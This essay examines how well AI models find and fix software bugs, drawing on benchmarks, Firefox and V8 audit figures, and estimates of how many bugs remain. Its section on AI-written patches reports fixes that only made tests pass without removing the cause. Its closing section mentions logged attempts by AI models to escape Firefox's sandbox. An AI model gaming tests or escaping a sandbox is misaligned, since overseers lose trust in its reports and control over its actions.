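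The comparison alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. A program that checks passwords may also compare a fingerprint with a stored value and behave differently when they match. To tell a legitimate check from a hidden trigger, the reader has to know what the program is supposed to do.

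## AI systems that read code and test what they suspect

Programmers rarely write down the purpose of their code in a form that a testing tool can use, but they leave plenty of evidence of it in names, comments, documentation and the way the rest of the program uses a result. Language models can read all of this. In *An age of experimentation* (2026), the OpenAI security researcher Thomas Dullien recalled that asking a computer for the intent of a piece of code had seemed impossible four or five years earlier.

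### What a model does when it audits code

Suppose a shop's packing program contains these two functions:

```
def box(items, number, size=10):
    """Return the items in one box. Boxes start at 1."""
    start = (number - 1) * size
    return items[start:start + size]

def box_count(items, size=10):
    """Return how many boxes to send."""
    return len(items) // size
```

Neither function crashes on an ordinary list, so a fuzzer that only watches for crashes would report nothing. A language model can get further:

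1. It infers the intent. The names and comments suggest that the shop sends boxes 1 up to `box_count(items)`, so every item should be in one of those boxes.
2. It recalls kinds of mistakes. Rounding down when counting containers is a common one.
3. It compares similar places. If the function that calculates postage rounds up, somebody may have fixed the mistake there and forgotten it here.
4. It proposes a failure. A list of 25 items needs three boxes, but `box_count` should return 2, so the last five items would never leave the shop.
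5. If it is an agent, it runs the code. `box_count(range(25))` returns 2, and `box(range(25), 3)` returns five items.

Until the agent runs the two functions, it is only predicting what they return. Running them shows the result, but not whether that result is a bug, because the code that prints the shipping labels might add 1 to the count. To find out, the agent has to read that code too, or run the whole program on an order of 25 items and see whether anything is missing.

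Real bugs also follow recurring patterns. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched Rust's standard library with an AI scanning system, and *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) sorts the bugs the system found into three kinds of misplaced trust. Some unsafe code relied on other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for stopping with an error, some relied on users to have written their own parts correctly, and some relied on the underlying system. A panic can cause a bug when, for example, a function marks a list as longer and then calls a user's function to fill each new place. If the user's function panics halfway, the clean-up code may try to free values that were never put in the list.

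A missing check is harder to notice than a wrong line, because no line looks suspicious. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* tested this by removing one check from finished reorganisations of real code and asking agents to verify the work. When the code had only moved to new files, and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. After a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions. When the rewrite kept one matching rule for each old check, they restored it in all 11 sessions. Agents may do better when each old check has a visible counterpart, although the experiment didn't isolate this factor.

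The set-up for the last step can be very simple. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. Claude read the code, identified a possible bug, ran the program to check it, and repeated this as many times as it chose. It finished with either a statement that there was no bug or a bug report, and only a bug report can come with a witness.

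Even AI agents that can run code report suspected bugs faster than reviewers confirm them. Claude Mythos produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and if the firms received the best candidates first, the rate for the other 21,119 could be much lower.

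Bug reports are much faster to check when they include a witness. In November, pancake (2026), who maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, described in *Myths in R2Land* receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, each with steps to reproduce the failure and a crash log. Pancake could test every report and found no false positives. The project had been through years of fuzzing and static analysis, and pancake had already fixed everything found by an earlier audit with OpenAI's tools. These were memory errors, though, which inserted checks can turn into crashes, so nobody had to decide what radare2 was supposed to do.

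### Prediction without running

Endless loops are a good test of how well a model can predict a program's behavior from its code alone, because running a program can't, in general, confirm that it will never stop. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools. The models had to judge from the source code whether each program stops on every input. About two thirds of the programs do. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a good score, because a model may answer "unknown" or make mistakes.

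The competition's scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct that the program always stops | 2 |
| Correct that it can run forever, with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct that it can run forever, without a valid witness | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 |
| Wrong that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrong that it always stops | −32 |

Answering "always stops" gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. The researchers therefore asked each model about every program many times and counted a verdict only if ten answers agreed. If a model gets a program wrong in half its attempts, ten answers will agree on the wrong verdict about one time in 1,000. A mistake that the model makes every time will still pass this check.

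With this voting, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the tool that won the competition, scored higher. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 546 with voting and −5,145 without it. The comparison with the tools is rough because each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program, while the models ran on more expensive hardware. The models may also have seen some of the programs and their correct answers in training, since both are public.

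For a program that can run forever, the model also had to supply a witness, a short proof that a run never ends. The witness was a graph of program states containing a cycle that a run could repeat forever. In one example, a variable starts between −5 and 5, eventually reaches 0, and leaves the program stuck in its loop. A separate tool checked whether the program could really follow the graph.

Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of this kind and 40.7% of Sonnet 4.5's came with a valid witness. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so the checking tool rejected its graphs for their content. The model may recognise a loop that looks endless without identifying exactly why it never ends, or it may identify the reason but fail to express it in such a demanding form. Sultan and colleagues propose a simpler kind of witness, a logical condition describing the inputs that make the program run forever.

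Either way, a user who gets a bare verdict can't tell whether it is well-founded or a lucky guess. The scores also fell as programs got longer, and half the programs tested had no more than about 6,000 tokens, far less than most commercial software. But both models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at finding bugs, so the study probably understates what current models can do.

### An agent and a fuzzer on the same code

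*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two automatic systems that Google uses to find bugs in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. It runs continuously on many machines and usually reaches new code within a few hours. Big Sleep is a language model agent that runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test program for each bug it suspects. Both send the failures they find to the same system, which sorts the crashes and files the reports.

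Groß counted what each had reported between April and September 2026. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's total included many configuration problems, which were real but had little effect on security. Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports included many duplicates, because one bug can cause slightly different crashes that look like separate bugs. One of its reports from May was closed automatically the same day when the test program stopped failing, most likely because a developer had fixed the same bug under another report. Groß calls the final count roughly a tie. He gives no cost per bug because nobody has tuned either system to be cheap, so the comparison can't show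 which is the better use of money.

In the six months of reports, the two systems overlapped on 25% of the specific bugs. Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once a developer fixes a bug reported by one system, the other can no longer find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%. Even at 60%, there are many bugs that only one of the two approaches would find, and Groß recommends using both.

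Bugs that depend on timing are probably among those an agent is better placed to find than a fuzzer. The summary of Groß's 2023 talk on Fuzzilli at the security conference OffensiveCon listed concurrency bugs as still hard to find through fuzzing. A fuzzer has to hit on the right program and the right timing together, while an agent can notice that two pieces of code share data and write a test for that case. Fuzzing should have the advantage when a bug comes from an odd combination of features that no reader has reason to suspect, because a fuzzer can try combinations without first suspecting a bug.

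### Tests that an agent writes

Many bugs in a JavaScript engine show up as crashes. Finding the others requires a rule for correct behavior, which an agent can try to infer. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had Claude Opus 4.1 read Python packages and propose general properties the code should satisfy, for instance that decoding an encoded message gives back the original. The agent then wrote tests that check each property on many inputs from an ordinary random generator, ran them, and decided whether each failure came from a bug or a badly written test.

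On 100 packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500. Two of the researchers examined 50 reports chosen at random from the top-scoring 80% and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Random numbers from a certain distribution should never be negative, but NumPy sometimes returned negative ones because it subtracted two nearly equal numbers and the rounding error was larger than the difference. The maintainers accepted a fix.

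The agent's weak point is that it can't tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. It reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended, because the function supports several calendars. People find such cases difficult too. The two reviewers' first judgments agreed only moderately more often than chance. Before filing its most important reports, Anthropic had three experts review them, for an average of an hour per bug, and dropped any bug that even one of them was unsure about.

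### Twenty-one logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested directly how much depends on knowing the rule. It defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. `box_count` has one. The researchers compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them.
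- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always keeps a rule. A step that doesn't work points to a bug.
- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model helps to set up a fuzzer and writes the checks that decide whether a result is wrong.
- In LLM-driven symbolic execution, the model directs a tool that runs the program on unknowns.

An informal proof about `box_count` would number the items from 0, so that item i is in box i // 10 + 1. The shop sends that box only if its number is at most n // 10, where n is the number of items. With 25 items, the last is number 24, which is in box 3, but 25 // 10 is 2, so the shop doesn't send that box. The proof fails at this step, and n = 25 is a witness to the bug. The same step fails whenever n isn't a multiple of 10.

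Rocq checked every step of Claude's proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries. An informal proof has no such check, so one that appears to succeed may hide an error. But if a model is looking for bugs and its argument breaks down on some case, it can run the program on that case to see whether the bug is real.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from SQLite, eight from image-png, a library for PNG images, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if the faulty and repaired versions gave different results on at least one input. The repaired version thus served as the oracle, but the model never saw it, and the researchers scored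 each run only after it had ended. They ran each method three times per bug.

The model had to work out the violated rule from the code in half of the trials, and the researchers told it the rule in the others.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
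| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The rule helped the proofs most, probably because a proof needs a statement to prove, while a reviewer can start from a line that looks odd. A model that has to guess the statement may choose one that the code satisfies, and its proof will then succeed without revealing a bug.

Fuzzing gained almost nothing from the rule. Fuzzing needs both a check that recognises a wrong result and an input that produces one, and the scores don't show which was missing. A longer fuzzing campaign might have found more. For symbolic execution, the figures suggest that the model found most of the bugs by reading the code, and that the engine could rarely confirm what the model suspected.

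The test is small, so the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance. The scores also combine three attempts, and a method that finds a bug in one run out of five has about a 49% chance of finding it at least once in three runs. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule, but a model could find one by luck.

Telling the model the rule may also have helped it locate the bug. A rule such as "every item must be in a box that the shop sends" implies that the bug involves counting boxes, which narrows the search. The improvement from 11 to 20 may therefore come from both knowing the specification and having a hint about the location. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving the model the name of the faulty function without the rule.

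Without the rule, newer models did much better at code review. Of the nine models in this part of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Claude Opus 5.5 found 13, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*. Some of this progress may come from memory, since Antipov reports that the newer models remembered some of the 21 bugs when the researchers asked each model about them without showing it any code.

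### New bugs in a verifier and a compiler

Memory can't explain how a model finds bugs that nobody had reported. In the same project, Claude found such bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier, which must never accept an unsafe program. While trying to prove informally that the verifier follows this rule, Claude found more than a hundred places where it doesn't.

One of the bugs had been in the kernel since 2020 and let an ordinary user gain full control of the computer. The verifier rules out that certain pointers can equal 0, because they can't be null. This is correct for the full 64-bit address, but eBPF programs can also compare only the lower 32 bits, which can all be zero in a nonzero address such as 2^32. A 32-bit comparison with 0 can then come out as equal, and the verifier may never examine dangerous code that runs only in that case. Antipov reports that this bug made the verifier accept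 a dangerous memory read. The kernel's developers have received all the reports and have been publishing fixes for months.

The verifier's method of analysis is sound, but a programmer applied a correct rule where it doesn't hold. In Wolfram's terms this is an ordinary slip, because anyone can work out in a minute whether the rule covers 32-bit comparisons, although nobody seems to have asked for six years.

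Claude also found several dozen ways to break Rust's guarantee that code without unsafe parts never touches invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that takes five lines. The program creates a list of lists and takes a mutable reference to one element by row and column. Rust lets a programmer write a block of code in place of the column number, and here that block moves the row elsewhere and frees it. The compiler doesn't detect that this invalidates the reference, which ends up pointing at freed memory. A tool that checks Rust programs as they run confirmed the error.

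Users traced this bug to an April 2019 version of the compiler, so it had lasted more than seven years. Claude's witness is a program that the compiler should reject but accepts, as anyone can confirm. Even so, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, who isn't a Rust specialist, asked experienced Rust developers to check it before he filed a report. He was still holding back a batch of other candidates until somebody could check them. The bug was still open on 3 December. Rust's maintainers list about 178 similar problems, so they already knew that the promise has exceptions.

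Code review found a bug in macOS and another in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks its own firmware. In Caliptra, an attacker could replace the firmware after the check but before the chip loaded it. The macOS bug, which Apple attributed to a race condition, let any user change who owned system files and so take full control of the computer. Using something that may have changed since it was checked is a very common mistake. The Airbus program that checked two hardware inputs and then read them again before dividing had the same flaw.

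### Missing rules and missing computation

Irreducibility doesn't seem to be why the 21 logic bugs were hard to find. Telling the model the rule raised the proofs' score from 8 to 21, even though the rule contains no information about what the program will do on any input. If the difficulty had been working out the program's behaviour, knowing the rule would not have helped much.

Program B, which adds 1 to every number except possibly one, is the opposite case. Its specification is obvious, but knowing it doesn't help anyone find the input on which B fails. None of the 21 bugs can have been this hard, because once Claude knew the rule, it found a triggering input for each within three runs.

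The fuzzing results also support this. With the rule, informal proofs found 20 more bugs than fuzzing. So for these bugs, reading the code was a shortcut to a triggering input. Such bugs are in pockets of computational reducibility, and a model that reads code is a new way to find those pockets.

People who write formal proofs for a living report a similar shift. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, agree that the bugs are real. But they say such a run doesn't show whether the code is correct, and that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.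 Their company sells help with those choices, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but the logic-bug test supports it.

### Bugs that nobody has found

The test is biased because it includes only bugs that somebody had already found, understood and fixed. A bug whose trigger nobody can calculate or hit by chance would never be included. If half the bugs in SQLite were as hard as program B, the 21 would look the same, so the perfect score for proofs doesn't show how common unforeseeable bugs are.

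The new bugs are only a partial answer to this objection. While looking for the 21, the models and methods also found 316 others in the old versions of the same programs. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers. So the models can find bugs that people have not found, but these 127 are still bugs that someone or something was able to find.

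Comparing several models can give a rough idea of how many bugs all of them miss. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Echo, a software security company, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and checking process. After removing repeats, false alarms and behaviour that the documentation allows, Echo had 121 potential issues left. One of these was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

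If each model had found nearly everything, the three lists would be almost the same, but 100 of the 121 issues appear on only one list. Suppose each model has the same chance p of finding any given issue, independently of the others. The number of issues that exactly two models find, divided by the number that exactly one finds, should then be about p/(1 − p). That ratio is 20/100 here, which gives p = 1/6. All three models would miss a given issue with probability (5/6)^3, or about 58%. The 121 issues found would then be about 42% of a total of about 287, leaving roughly 166 unfound. Under these assumptions, all three models should find about 1.3 issues in common, and they found one.

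The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some issues are harder to find than others, so the models probably missed more than the calculation suggests. But if some false alarms survived Echo's checks, most of them would be on only one model's list, which would make the estimate too high. The low overlap may also be partly due to chance, because the same model can find different issues each time it runs. In that case, running one model several times would find many of the missing issues.

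The calculation also leaves out bugs that none of the models could find. Such bugs appear on none of the three lists, so the figures would be the same however many there were.

A benchmark can avoid this problem by starting from programs instead of bugs. Researchers could give a model a random selection of the five-state Turing machines from the busy beaver proof and ask which ones stop. Because they would already know every answer, they could count what the model missed as well as what it found. The score would measure how well a model can predict the behavior of programs that nobody chose for being understandable, though it would not carry over directly to commercial software.

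## Whether AI audits can find every bug

An audit doesn't show how many bugs it missed, so people can look at the same results and disagree about how many are left. After AI models had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, its maker, Mozilla, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will finally be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about.) But Wolfram thinks a program worth running can always do something we don't expect.

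### Finite and findable

Wolfram could agree that the defects are finite and still hold that they can be hard to find. His first Turing machine gives wrong answers for infinitely many numbers, but changing one table entry repairs it, so in that sense it has one defect. Program B, which may or may not fail on a single number, has at most one defect, but nobody can tell whether it is there without doing an enormous amount of computation.

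Mozilla's stronger argument is that people build Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct. Mozilla calls the browser complex but "not arbitrarily complex". It also reports that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the models had found, and that Claude Mythos Preview can find every kind of vulnerability that people can.

This claim is about security vulnerabilities in code that people designed. A tool that detects memory errors can confirm many of these without anyone deciding what a web page should look like. Wolfram's claim covers programs in general, including those nobody designed, and any specification. Mozilla could therefore find every memory error in Firefox without refuting him, and we can learn little about Firefox from his Turing machines.

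Mozilla's evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because its sample can't include bugs that nobody has found, and because a bug is easier to understand after a model has supplied a test that triggers it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a bug that fuzzers had missed for years. A web page can make a table cell span several rows, and Firefox caps the number. But a span of 0 means "down to the last row", which gets around the cap, and in a table with more than 65,535 rows the count no longer fits into its 16 bits. This explanation is easy to follow, but that doesn't mean many people would have thought to test such a table.

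Mozilla says in a footnote that its optimism depends on humans being able to understand the code. It warns that as AI does more of the development, code may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs may become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or faster. Wolfram's deeper kind of bug also occurs in programs that weren't written to be understood. Mozilla's argument doesn't apply to such code.

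### Repeated audits of Firefox

At first, successive AI audits of Firefox found more bugs, although each should find fewer than the last if audits were using up the bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files early in the year and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

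The model had changed, but by April Mozilla had also built its own system, which assigned many copies of a model to different files and had them write tests for the bugs they suspected. Still, a developer who assumed the first audit was complete would have been badly wrong.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outside researchers reported 41 of April's bugs. Besides the 271, Mozilla found another 111 itself, about a third of them with other techniques such as fuzzing. Those roughly 37 bugs are more than Mozilla fixed in a typical month of 2025, so the AI audits hadn't made the older methods redundant.

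Later figures are harder to compare. Mozilla used to group many of the bugs it found itself under one public entry, so the list for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*). Braun and Kerschbaumer say that each bug now gets its own entry, and warn that the number of entries is not a reliable measure of security (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

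The recent lists can at least be compared with each other:

- An update at the end of September fixed 76 vulnerabilities, according to Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*.
- Firefox 158, in mid-October, fixed 77, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026).
- Firefox 159, in late October, fixed 167, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*.

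The bugs are also about as serious as before. In Firefox 159, 108 of the 167 were of high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). That is 65%, compared with 66% of the 271 in April.

A rough calculation suggests that Mozilla's monthly number of security fixes fell after April but stayed high. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports, citing Mozilla, that since February the company had released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. If Mozilla released 25 fixes a month in 2025, seven times that over the nine months from February to October is about 1,575. February to April account for about 550 of these, leaving about 170 a month from May to October.

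OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026) reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year ago, and that Google's Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a Chrome bug that had survived for more than 13 years and reports that the Chrome team now combines several models because they have different strengths.

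None of this shows how many bugs remain, because the models, the instructions and the browser changed between audits. A fairer test would run one audit several times, with equal effort, on an unchanged version of the browser. In May, Mozilla said it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

### From candidates to fixes

The table compares Anthropic's published figures for 22 May and 2 November from its search of open-source software. The May figures, taken from Help Net Security, cover only Claude Mythos Preview, while the November figures, from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), include other Claude models.

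| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The number of fixes rose more than sixfold between May and November, but only about one in eight reported bugs has been fixed. Anthropic says progress is limited by the human capacity to check, report and fix bugs rather than by finding them. More than 31,000 candidates haven't had an outside review, though Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without one.

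The 94.2% includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because ordinary users can't reach the code. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questioned this rate when it was 91.4%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, judged three of five findings to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. In Anthropic's public ledger, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability information, but Anthropic has also corrected its figures downward. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November because many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

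A bug remains on computers that haven't installed its fix. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a weaker model than those that found the bugs, can identify some of them from the published fixes and exploit them in older versions of Firefox.

### Estimating what two searches missed

Duplicate bug reports waste maintainers' time, but they can help estimate how many bugs remain. If a second search mostly finds bugs that the first one found, there are probably few others. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks.

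Suppose one search finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40 bugs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the bugs, there are 100 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number found by both, here 40 × 30 / 12. The two searches found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain.

Google's fuzzer and its AI agent for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, led to 37 and 45 fixed vulnerabilities in six months. Groß reported that they overlapped on 25% of the specific bugs in that period, and on about 60% in separate experiments. To use the formula we need the number of bugs that both found, which depends on what these are percentages of. Here are the results for two possible definitions, if we apply both percentages to the same 37 and 45:

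| Overlap | Found by both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all bugs that either found | 16 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% of the fuzzer's 37 | 9 | 180 | 107 |
| 60% of all bugs that either found | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| 60% of the fuzzer's 37 | 22 | 75 | 15 |

Even if the method is sound, the number of bugs that neither system found could be anywhere from 3 to 107. Groß warned that the 25% tends to understate the overlap, which would make the estimate too high.

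The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate how many bugs a program has, but the estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same bugs. For example, suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, which each search has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each search has a 10% chance of finding. Each search finds about 90 bugs, and about 65 are found by both. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 125. The searches found about 115 different bugs between them, so about 10 would seem to remain, but the actual number is about 85, nearly all of them hard.

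Two language models probably share many blind spots because they have learned from much the same text, so an estimate of total bugs based on their searches is best read as a minimum. A fuzzer and an agent differ more in which bugs they find easily. If each tends to find what the other misses, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high, so for V8 we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

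Testers can avoid some of these problems by running both searches on the same version and fixing nothing until both have finished. They should also count two failures as the same bug if one repair removes both.

### New code and faulty fixes

Software under active development keeps acquiring new bugs. Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities a month, and a monthly audit finds 80% of those present. The number present will settle at 125 before each audit and 25 after it. If the audit finds only 10%, the numbers will settle at 1,000 and 900. In both cases the audit ends up finding 100 a month, so a steady number of bugs found, like Firefox's, doesn't show how many are left.

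The number of bugs left depends on how many new ones developers add and what share each audit finds. Checking changes as they arrive helps because a change is much smaller than the whole program. In May, Mozilla planned to scan each change to Firefox as developers made it, and Antipov reports that Mozilla now checks new changes.

Fixes also change code, and AI systems write many of them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose vulnerabilities that had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the official repairs. In some attempts the model had only one try, while in others it could check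 its work and try again.

An attempted fix counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the bug and didn't wrongly change anything else. The researchers had expected the models to fail, or to introduce new vulnerabilities, more than 30% of the time. Both models did worse than expected, with low success rates. Some fixes covered only part of the vulnerable code. Others added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause, or subtly changed what the program did.

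A plausible fix can introduce another bug. The function `box_count` rounds down and leaves the last items behind. The quickest repair is to add 1 to its result. For 25 items it then correctly returns 3, so the test that exposed the bug passes. But for 20 items it also returns 3, and the shop sends an empty box. A correct repair rounds up, for example with `(len(items) + size - 1) // size`.

The 1Password test probably overstates how often AI-written fixes fail in general, since the researchers chose only bugs whose official repair was complicated. The models also graded their own fixes, although each graded the other's too, and people examined the disagreements. Newer models may do better. But ordinary checks miss failures of this kind. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend checking that the original bug no longer occurs and that the existing tests still pass, but say this doesn't guarantee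 a good fix. Adding 1 in `box_count` would pass both checks if no existing test used a multiple of ten.

### What a clean audit shows

A clean AI audit shows that one search found nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how often that search finds bugs that exist. In Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5's code review found 11 when it had to guess the rule the program broke, and 20 when the researchers gave it the rule.

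If 50 out of 100 programs each have one bug of this kind, a model that has to guess the rules will miss about 24 of the bugs. About 74 programs will get a clean result, and roughly a third of these will have a bug. If the model knows the rules, it will miss only two or three bugs, and about 5% of the programs with a clean result will have one. These figures assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. They are also optimistic, because bugs that nobody has found are probably harder to find than the 21 in the test.

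Someone who receives a clean audit should therefore first ask which specification it used. An audit for memory errors doesn't show whether the shop sends every box. If the model worked out the rules itself, the auditor should list them, because someone who knows the program may quickly spot a wrong or missing one.

The choice of method also matters, because reading code, fuzzing and attempting a proof find different bugs. The number of clean fuzzing runs gives an upper limit on how often random inputs cause a failure. There is no similar formula for how likely bugs are to remain after a model has read the code and found none.

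Readers of an audit also need to know how much the model searched. In May, Mozilla's system looked mainly at files and functions that people or automatic signals had picked out, so a clean result for one file was little evidence about the rest. The auditor should name the model, the version of the program and the number of attempts, and say how many suspected bugs nobody has checked. Repeating an audit helps if the model missed bugs by chance, but not if it can't recognise them.

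A good way to test an audit is to see whether it finds known bugs. Ben Asher and colleagues first tested Claude on old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced many of them, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had seen some in training. Bugs made public after the model's training or planted in secret avoid this problem, though planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones.

Even a good audit isn't enough for some code. Proving code correct makes sense when a rare failure would do serious harm and the specification is short. Good candidates include code that reads untrusted files and code that checks permissions. When threads share data, a model checker can search the design for rare orders of events, as one did for the SQLite bug.

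If nobody can say what a piece of code should do or why it works, it is usually better to simplify or remove it, which can also eliminate undiscovered bugs. Firefox's sandbox limits what a web page can do to the computer. Researchers had escaped it several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default in the privileged part of the browser instead of repairing each case. Its logs record many later attempts by the AI models to escape this way, which the new design stopped.

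Such changes take a lot of work in old software. Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ in Rust, but it can arrange the code so that one missed bug does limited damage. To take over a computer through Firefox, an attacker usually needs at least one bug in the code that displays pages and another that lets them escape the sandbox.
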